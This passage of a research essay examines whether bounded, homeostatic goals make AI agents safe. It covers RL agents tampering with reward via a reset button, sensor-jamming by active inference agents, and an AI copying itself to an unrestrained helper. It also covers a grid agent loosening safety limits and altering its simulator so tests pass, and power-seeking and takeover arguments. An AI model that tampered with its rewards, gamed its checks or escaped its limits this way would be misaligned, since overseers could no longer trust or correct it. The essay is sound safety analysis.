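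On a smaller grid with only two needs, Metoyer could calculate the best policy exactly. Being able to press reset added just 0.012 points when a need took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and 0.048 when it took 40. The gain is tiny because, without reset, the key and the door relieve the same needs a few steps later.

### What PPO learned

Metoyer trained agents for two million steps per run with PPO, one of the algorithms that failed in Pihlakas's grid worlds. PPO calculates how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted. An option called advantage normalisation rescales these differences within each batch of experience, so that their typical size stays the same whether rewards are large or small. The table shows results with and without it. A run counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

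| Task | Steps for a need to fill | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset button cut the total from 71 solved runs out of 80 to 2.

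The agents that failed tampered with little skill, and their choices among the seven actions stayed close to random. When needs grew slowly, they pressed reset on 6 to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance. When needs grew quickly, they pressed it on 19 to 27%. Even this unskilled pressing kept the average drive at 0.02 to 0.04 and collected 93 to 96% of the cap. The DoorKey agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half the reward from the best routes that solved the same layouts.

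The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, as its advocates would expect, but PPO still failed to learn it. The objective did not cause this failure, because an agent that optimised the reward better would have opened the door, whereas better optimisation of a bad proxy tends to make things worse.

The agent also did worse with needs and a reset button than with no needs. In DoorKey with normalisation, it solved 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone. Adding slowly growing needs raised the number of solved runs to 20, and adding the reset button lowered it to 1. In KeyCorridor, the agent solved all 20 runs with the task reward alone.

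### Why the button was so harmful

Part of the explanation is that the reset removes the guidance that the needs were meant to provide. An agent that acts at random presses reset about once every seven steps. If a need takes 160 steps to fill, it is typically at about 0.04 when the agent reaches the key, so picking up the key earns about 0.002 points. Without the reset, the first pick-up earns at least 0.25. But lost guidance can't be the full explanation, because agents with no needs to guide them did better.

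Metoyer's untested explanation is that the frequent small rewards for pressing outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when PPO rescales each batch. The training records are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset reached the goal, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but still failed in the end, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. The others had reached the goal by chance and learned little from it. The runs without rescaling can't show how much it matters, because even agents with only the task reward failed in all 20 of those DoorKey runs.

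### A price for pressing

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press, in DoorKey with slow needs and normalisation.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical presses per episode | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 39 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 27 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1. Agents with that penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a reset button, and 7 of the 20 pressed the button at least once per episode on average.

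The cap helps explain why such a small penalty worked. At 0.01 per press, 27 presses subtract 0.27 points, which leaves the agent with most of its 0.75. At 0.1, the same habit would subtract 2.7 points, more than three times the most the agent can earn by meeting its needs. If every press earned another 0.75, a penalty of 0.1 would make little difference. A bounded reward therefore lets a smaller penalty deter tampering. But the designer still has to detect each act of tampering to penalize it, and a designer who can do that may be able to block it altogether.

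### Farming with and without a cap

In DoorKey with normalisation, some agents without a reset button failed in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again (farming). This was more common when needs grew faster. None of the 20 runs ended in farming when a need took 160 steps to fill, compared with 4 at 60 steps, 9 at 40 and 18 at 30. All nine runs in the first table that failed without a reset ended in farming.

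These agents lost reward by farming. It relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, where each adds 1 to the drive. In the fastest setting, where a need filled in 20 steps, agents that farmed received between −1.27 and −1.54 points per episode from their needs. Solving would have given them more reward on every layout that Metoyer checked.

Farming also disappeared when Metoyer switched off normalisation. In tests with three bonus sizes and needs that filled in 40 steps, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalisation and in none of 60 without it. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, typically peaking at 28 pickups per episode when needs grew fastest. Nearly all had stopped by the end of training, and every run solved the task.

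Metoyer also tried an uncapped bonus, which gave a fixed amount for every rewarded event, including repeats. With normalisation off, all 20 runs farmed this bonus, whereas none had farmed the capped one. The agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected 77 points in bonuses, while the task itself gives at most 1. The uncapped reward favoured farming, so better training would only have made the agents farm more efficiently. This comparison is the study's best evidence for bounded rewards, because under a cap, farming is a mistake that better training can correct.

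### How far the result reaches

Both tasks are small, and Metoyer used only one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One setting rewards PPO for varied choices, which may have helped keep the policies near random. The comparison with solving routes came after the experiments and assumed an agent that sees the whole grid. Metoyer registered predictions before most of the runs, and 9 of the 23 failed, including the prediction that farming would persist in KeyCorridor. The prediction that the reset would displace the task held in both worlds.

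A more important restriction is that solving the task earned up to 1 point that the reset couldn't supply. If an agent's only goals are its needs, the reset can supply the whole reward. Suppose an agent is 40 units short of food, its drive is the size of the shortfall, and a meal is ten steps away. Eating the meal and resetting the gauge both earn 40 points, but the reset earns them immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay makes the meal worth about a tenth less. The cap doesn't protect against tampering because it applies equally to both. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals and the foraging agents of Dulberg and colleagues have goals of this kind, and they didn't tamper because they had no way to reset the gauge.

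### A planner with the same button

An active inference agent with an accurate model could find the policy that PPO missed if it planned far enough ahead. With seven actions, there are about 230 trillion sequences of 17 moves, so it couldn't compare them all. Champion and colleagues mention search methods that explore them selectively. A planner that looked only three steps ahead would usually predict the relief from pressing reset but not the reward at the goal.

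Active inference also gives the agent more reason to press, because it scores plans by their distance from the agent's preferences at every step. The cap of 0.75 therefore no longer applies. If Metoyer's reward had been the negative of the current drive, an agent whose needs stayed at 0.5 would lose 0.75 points per step, or 480 over a full episode. A single press with a penalty of 0.1 would make up for that penalty immediately. The penalty that stopped PPO from pressing would not stop the planner, though the planner might well go on to solve the task too.

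Active inference might do better on curiosity. Metoyer's reset switched off the need to explore along with the other two needs. An active inference agent calculates information gain from its own uncertainty, which the reset does not reduce, so it would still have a reason to find out what is behind the door.

Active inference also has some protection against tampering with the goal itself. An agent that judges its plans by its present preferences gains nothing by replacing them with preferences that are easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues similarly recommend that reinforcement learning agents evaluate future outcomes with their current reward function. But such an agent may also resist legitimate changes to its goal, like the agent in an earlier section that locked the thermostat dial.

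### Preferences over readings or over states

Whether an active inference agent gains from altering its sensors depends on what its preferences refer to. If they refer to readings, the risk term compares predicted readings with preferred ones. If they refer to hidden states, meaning the actual condition of the world, the score becomes

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,P(s|C)] + E_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]$$

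In the earlier room example, the thermometer is right 90% of the time. Here, the agent's preference gives "warm" a probability of 0.9. The agent knows it can heat the room, jam the thermometer so it always reads "warm", or do both. Without heating, the room is certain to be cold. The table gives the expected free energy of each plan one step ahead, where lower is better.

| Plan | Preference over readings | Preference over states |
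|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Jam the thermometer | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Do both | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the agent's preference is over readings, jamming the thermometer is better than heating the room, even if both take the same effort. The ambiguity term makes the problem worse, because a working thermometer is sometimes wrong, while a jammed one gives a perfectly predictable reading. If the preference is over states, leaving the room cold becomes by far the worst plan. But the agent still does best by both heating the room and jamming the thermometer, because jamming makes the reading predictable.

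This calculation leaves out the agent's need for accurate readings when it makes later decisions. An agent with a jammed thermometer won't notice when the boiler fails, and one that plans for later corrections would count the jammed thermometer as a loss. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning. If an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act well. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own sensor that the agent doesn't otherwise use.

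Preferences over readings are common in practice. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the standard software of the time used them. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who run active inference agents in environments built for reinforcement learning often make the reward signal itself the preferred observation. Such an agent prefers to observe a high reward, so it has as much reason to tamper with the signal as a reward maximiser does. Even if prior preferences make reward a property of the agent and not of its environment, as *Active inference* argues, the agent still checks those preferences against readings from the environment, through sensors it may be able to reach.

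### What it takes for preferences over states to work

The idea of tying goals to a modelled world comes from a debate about reinforcement learning. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recounts how Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control what it observes. In 2012, Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations.

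Everitt and colleagues find that this works under certain conditions. The agent's beliefs have to track the real state of the task, which is possible only if its observations sometimes reveal that state. In one of their grid worlds, the agent earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area, but it can also stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. When it tries to add a fifth picture, they all come off. A model trained to predict what the camera will show therefore has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If nothing ever exposed the fakes, the model could predict the camera's view without distinguishing them from diamonds.

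The protection in the room example also depends on the agent knowing that a jammed thermometer is unreliable. Suppose the thermometer jams on "warm" in a cold room, and the agent's model does not include that possibility. If the agent starts out unsure whether the room is warm, two "warm" readings raise its confidence to 99%. If the readings changed just after it touched the thermometer, it may learn that touching thermometers heats rooms. It would then tamper to reach its preferred state, unaware that it was deceiving itself.

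The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must have no reason to change its own model. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove that reason by having the agent plan as though it will always use its current model. Active inference has a similar interpretation problem, because a preference for a warm room is useful only if the designer knows which of the model's states means "warm".

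The tampering problem returns if an agent has to learn its goal from a signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied with the world and has to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward did, and no observation can prove otherwise. Active inference agents that learn their preferences from a signal of approval would face the same ambiguity, even if those preferences were about hidden states.

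The needs existed only as numbers in the software, and Metoyer's reset button really did set them to zero. If a designer had treated the needs as the hidden states and given the agent a preference for low needs, pressing the button would have fully satisfied that preference. To prevent this, the preference would have to refer to whatever the needs stand for, such as an open door.

### The missing experiment

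Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an active inference agent could falsify its own readings, and most of the discussion is conceptual. The forum post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* asks what would stop a paperclip-making agent from connecting its sensors to a simulator that shows endless paperclips. Its author doubts that well-chosen preferences are enough and suggests that competing preferences might help. An agent that wanted both to feel successful and to look successful to a friend would be harder to satisfy with an illusion. But an agent that controlled all its sensors could also fake the friend's approval. The author admits to limited knowledge of the active inference literature.

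Other people could exploit the same weakness. *Artificial Id* (2026) is about agents whose drives adapt to what they experience. It warns that an attacker could steer such an agent by corrupting its observations or the apparent results of its actions. The paper leaves open whether analyses of reward tampering apply to these agents.

The closest experiment is by Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*. Their active inference agent searches a 6 by 6 grid for food and water and dies if it runs out of food, water or oxygen. Drinking means going underwater, which uses up oxygen. The agent observes its body only through three noisy gauges, and its preferences are over observations. Under the standard settings, it survived for 56% of an episode on average. When a fixed rule made the gauge for the most urgent need more reliable and the other two less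 reliable, survival rose to 83%.

The agent in Grimbly and colleagues' experiment could move, eat and drink, but it couldn't alter its gauges. Adding an action that makes the thirst gauge read full without supplying water would turn the experiment into a test of tampering. Survival is already measured from the true state of the body, so an agent that settled for the false reading would die of thirst and its score would fall. Researchers could then repeat the test with preferences over the body's true levels, once with an agent that knows what the new action does to the gauge and once with an agent that has to find out.

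## Would a capable agent with bounded goals still grab resources?

A capable planner might hire guards, stockpile resources and write a new version of itself, and there is a long-standing argument that it would do so even if its goals were bounded. The small experiments so far don't test this argument, because none of their agents could do any of these things.

### Making sure

The agent in the first section that wanted exactly 100 paperclips gained 0.0099 points when scales, a lock and a guard raised its chance of success from 99% to 99.99%. A second guard, a spare bin and a wall would each add to that. If each measure removes 99% of the remaining chance of failure, each adds a hundredth as much as the one before. But an agent that loses nothing by taking resources and has no other use for them will take them even to gain a billionth of a point.

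Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, for an agent turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. The same page includes an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want to depose its masters. In the argument, though, the agent takes resources because they help a little and nothing in its goal counts against taking them, so the argument doesn't assume any desire to depose people.

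In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas sees a similar danger in safety goals. He imagines an AI that devotes the universe's resources to verifying that it is 100% safe, and proposes diminishing returns for safety checks as well. But the returns from guarding paperclips already diminish a hundredfold at each step, and that stops an agent only if something else competes for the resources.

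The small size of the gain matters when taking resources is risky. Suppose seizing a warehouse would raise the agent's chance of success from 99% to 99.99%, but a failed attempt would lose it everything. The attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 99.01% likely to work. A maximiser that has 100 paperclips and could seize a million would take the same risk at any chance better than one in 10,000. One commenter on *Risk-averse AIs* likewise expects risk-neutral AIs to attempt takeover more often than risk-averse ones.

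This protection fails if the agent is so capable that its attempt is almost sure to work, or if the agent is doing badly. An agent with only a 10% chance of making its 100 paperclips would accept any attempt with slightly better odds. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this to human hunger, which is compatible with being a good person as long as food is cheap. Almost anyone who had to lie, cheat or steal to eat would probably do it. A bounded goal therefore restrains an agent best when the agent can easily meet it by permitted means.

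### Filling the barn

A homeostatic agent that has eaten enough loses reward if it eats more, but not if it stores more food, because the penalty for excess applies only to what it has eaten.

Suppose the harvest fails one year in ten, at random, and the agent plans ten years ahead. It eats its fill in good years and eats stored food in bad ones. If the barn is empty in a bad year, the agent goes 10 units short and incurs a squared penalty of 100. The table shows how its prospects depend on how much food it stores at the start, assuming it can't refill the barn later.

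| Years of food stored | Expected hungry years | Expected penalty | Gain from the last year's food stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.35 | 34.9 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 8.5 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The agent never overeats, but it plans ten years ahead, so it gains from each extra year's food up to the tenth. If storage is free, it stores ten years' supply, and an agent that planned for a century would store a hundred. The agent has this incentive under Keramati and Gutkin's objective, which is to minimise the discounted sum of future drive, because stored food lowers that sum. An active inference agent that prefers to be fed has much the same incentive.

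Storing food is sensible, and people do it too. It becomes a problem when the food would otherwise have gone to someone else. A designer could add a set-point for the amount of food in the barn, but the agent could then buy farmland or take control of the river. Pihlakas suggests that reducing risk too much in the short term may make an agent more fragile in the long term. That would restrain an agent only where the effect is real, for example where full barns attract thieves, and the agent knows about it.

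### Building a helper

A designer might try to avoid all this by building an agent that settles for less than the best. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong argued that an agent able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its level, which is to become a maximiser:

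$$E[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

This holds because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't.

The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser would be good enough for the agent, but not that the agent would prefer it to other ways of reaching its level. One commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which the agent has no other way. On a game show, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where it is offered 9 and, if it refuses, 10. An agent content with 9 will accept the first offer, so before the toss it expects 8.5 paperclips, which is below its level. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and so expects 9, which means the agent can reach its level only by rewriting itself as a maximiser before the toss.

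Armstrong's agent has an open-ended utility and a rule for when to stop, whereas a homeostatic agent's target is part of what it values. Another commenter described an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would have no reason to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function. Both are right, because an agent with a two-sided target, such as exactly 100 paperclips, has no use for a helper that makes endless paperclips, but it can use one that works endlessly to ensure that there are exactly that number.

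The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this objection in the comments on Pihlakas's post. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is "lazy", in that it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, but it can rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy then works tirelessly on the fortress, with almost no effort from the original. Byrnes adds that giving the AI other things to do doesn't help, because it can do them while the copy builds.

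Pihlakas agreed that this could happen and gave several replies, one of which was that a powerful agent should never have a single goal. If it has many, he argued, pouring resources into one wall is inefficient, and the agent should turn to something else. This works when the goals compete for the agent's time, but a helper removes that competition. Several goals still restrain the agent if the helper's work would damage one of them, for example if the fortress cut off the agent's water. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly argued that the more things an agent cares about, the more likely it is that anything left out is connected to one of them. The protection therefore depends on which goals the agent has, as with the factory agent that had no reason to avoid polluting a river.

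Pihlakas also rejected the assumption that the helper has no downside for the agent, since the agent is responsible for whatever its helper does. A set-point of zero people harmed would support this, because it covers harm no matter who causes it. Whether legal liability deters the agent depends on the chance of being caught. If the helper raises the agent's chance of success by 0.0099 and the agent would forfeit its one point if caught, a 1% chance of detection is just enough to deter it. That chance would not deter an agent with far more to gain, and a capable agent might reduce its risk of detection well below 1%.

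Another reply was that a properly built helper would respect diminishing returns and the main agent's set-points, but this doesn't explain why the agent would build such a helper. An agent wants its helper to share its goals, so the helper inherits any restraint that is part of those goals. It doesn't inherit laziness, which penalizes only the agent's own effort. By the same reasoning, the helper would inherit a target that penalizes both too many and too few paperclips, but it would also inherit the wish to be more certain of reaching that target.

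Finally, Pihlakas said that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. That is a reasonable answer to Byrnes, but it means that set-points alone can't be relied on to stop a capable agent from grabbing resources. The claim that homeostasis is necessary, which Pihlakas describes as an intuition, is also open to doubt, since an agent that only imitated careful people might be safe without set-points. Another commenter supported the design for agents of roughly human ability that can't copy themselves in large numbers.

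### A proof about objectives that score outcomes

In the March 2026 paper mentioned in the first section, Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about capable agents with flawed objectives. They begin with two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about the world, like the untrained robot that falls over, while the other knows the world perfectly and maximises an objective unrelated to people's wishes. They consider cases where the first does tolerably well by human standards and the second does terribly, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two agents' performance levels.

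They then ask how much an objective must reveal about people's wishes for a fully informed agent to stay above the threshold. The answer is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{KL}\big[\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big]$$

bits. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the true value that the second agent achieves. Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the divergence between the two coins grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the best chance.

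In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, $\bar\sigma$ drops out. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should end up somewhere acceptable at least half the time. The divergence is then about 4 bits, and the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the length of a novel. The multiplier is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be attainable, so must specify a great many acceptable ones. For a realistic coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

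The theorem has several conditions:

- The objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes it before the agent learns about the world.
- The agent knows the world and finds the best plan.
- How good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other, or about which outcomes are attainable.

A set-point can meet the conditions on the objective, so having a best attainable level doesn't exempt an agent from the theorem. The proof also requires a best outcome, a second best and so on, with ties allowed. A target of 100 paperclips fits, since 100 is best, 99 and 101 tie for second, and 98 and 102 come next. An objective that always rewards one more paperclip doesn't fit unless someone caps it, because it has no best outcome.

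Marklund and colleagues give an example of how a bounded goal can go wrong. A coding agent runs a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. This objective is bounded because the agent can't do better than no outages and every test passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent meets both targets but leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

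Set-points also create ties, because countless possible worlds contain exactly 100 paperclips and the agent values them equally. In the proof, the agent breaks ties by a fixed order unrelated to what people want, so it may well rearrange the world for no reason. An agent that broke ties by doing as little as possible would probably leave the world alone. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because its choices would depend on its actions as well as their outcomes.

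It is unrealistic to assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for a particular arrangement of a power grid, but not for a broad group such as "the agent left things much as they were", which an agent could nearly always achieve. With one such group, $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1, and the minimum in the example falls from 4 million bits to 4. The theorem then doesn't show whether a safe objective is hard or easy to write.

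The theorem only partly applies to active inference agents. The proof covers agents that maximise the expected value of a fixed score for outcomes, whereas expected free energy also depends on how uncertain the agent's predictions are. This difference has little effect on the agent's behaviour when its preferences are very narrow.

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However little information the designer can supply, some objective gives better results than uninformed behaviour, provided that the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to

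$$P_0(\pi)\,\exp\big(\lambda \times \text{expected score of } \pi\big)$$

where $P_0$ is its starting distribution over harmless policies and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose there are a million ordinary policies and one drastic policy that scores 0.01 higher, all with equal starting probabilities. With $\lambda$ at 100, the agent picks the drastic policy about three times in a million. At 1,000 it does so 2% of the time, and at 2,000 almost always. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but doesn't tell the designer where it is.

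An active inference agent that picks policies with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$ has the same form, so it has some of this protection. Narrower preferences increase the differences in $G$, which has the same effect as raising $\lambda$. A related design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary policies. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a researcher who proposes risk-averse AIs says that how to train one is an open problem.

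### From useful to catastrophic

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises earlier proofs that capable agents will seek power. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He gives himself as an example. He would find more money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

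The paperclip and barn examples show that resources are useful to an agent with bounded goals. To conclude that the agent will pursue them, we must also assume that nothing it values weighs against doing so. Pursuing them to the point of catastrophe further requires that the agent can overcome human opposition and hardly cares about what it destroys.

One of the proofs that Thorstad examines, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, can be turned into an argument for bounded goals. In the proof, an agent cares about several regions of the universe and can move resources between them. If the state of one region can change the agent's utility by at most $c$, the agent will take that region's resources whenever using them elsewhere gains it more than $c$. An open-ended maximiser can always find such a gain if there are enough resources. An agent that is 99% sure of its 100 paperclips, with a utility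 of 1 for success and 0 for failure, can gain at most 0.01 in expected utility, so even a small concern for people, worth 0.02, would be enough to protect them. Thorstad mentions bounded utilities and risk aversion among the familiar ways of blocking such trades.

This argument depends on the kind of bound. Under a squared penalty, even a small chance of a large error can matter a lot, so the agent might have to care far more about people. The designer also has to express that concern correctly, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem is about how hard that could be.

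Thorstad wrote before Marklund and colleagues' paper appeared, but some of his criticisms apply to it. He complains that theorists describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't, when existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent learns everything about the world but can't use that knowledge to improve its objective. They acknowledge this restriction and suggest that agents should keep learning what people want, by asking or observing them. They also leave open whether their result applies to systems that are trained and then frozen, as many current ones are. Thorstad's complaint that theorists ignore the designer is weaker here, because the theorem measures how much the designer would have to specify.

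### Which remedies work

The table compares five remedies for an agent with set-points. The last column shows whether each is already part of homeostatic reinforcement learning (HRL) or active inference.

| Remedy | Endless guarding and hoarding | Unrestrained helpers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for the agent's effort | Stops when the charge exceeds the gain | No protection | Addition to both |
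| Charge for impact on the world | Stops when the charge exceeds the gain | Protects if the measure covers what helpers do | Addition to both |
| Short planning horizon | Limited to what is useful within the horizon | Helper may outlast the horizon | Part of both |
| Aspiration range | Stops once the expected result is in range | Partial protection | Addition to both |
| Preferred spread of outcomes | Stops if the preference is wide enough | Protects under the same condition | Part of active inference |

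In the barn example, a penalty of 1 point for each year's food makes the agent stop at four years. Homeostatic agents can have a natural version of this penalty, such as the need to recover from fatigue that Laurencon and colleagues gave theirs. But fatigue affects only the agent's own body, so this penalty fails in the same way as laziness does in Byrnes's example. A penalty for impact can cover helpers if someone can measure their effects and decide what counts as normal. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggests setting fixed limits on energy, area and computing, and letting the agent accept 89 to 95% certainty. The reader also notes that Bostrom considered similar limits and still thought the agent would be extremely difficult to constrain.

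Shortening the planning horizon is simple, and an agent that planned only one year ahead would store no more than one year's food. In homeostatic reinforcement learning the discount factor has a similar effect, and active inference agents compare policies of a limited length. That length is often limited because longer policies take more computation, so it may grow as computers improve. A short horizon also has drawbacks. The language models that shared an energy reserve drained it because they gave too little weight to later rounds, and an agent that gives no weight to anything after tonight has no reason to switch off its helper tomorrow.

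An agent with an aspiration range can miss its target by being too certain of success. If it aims for an expected penalty of 5 to 10 points, it would store two years' food, for a penalty of 8.5. A helper that stored ten years' food would reduce the penalty to zero, which is outside the range, so under Armstrong's inequality the agent has no reason to build one. But the range applies only to the average penalty, so the agent could still gamble. If it had a 92% chance of releasing the helper and an 8% chance of storing nothing, its average penalty would be 8, which is within the range.

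Only the preferred spread is specific to active inference, and it works only if the preference is wide, as with the guarded paperclips. An agent that considers only next year and prefers a 10% chance of hunger has no reason to fill a barn, but few designers would think to specify that preference.

Even a wide preference doesn't limit the information-seeking part of expected free energy. A capable agent that is fed, safe and content with its odds of staying that way might still want laboratories, sensors and computers to learn more, and a set-point for food would not limit how many it acquired.
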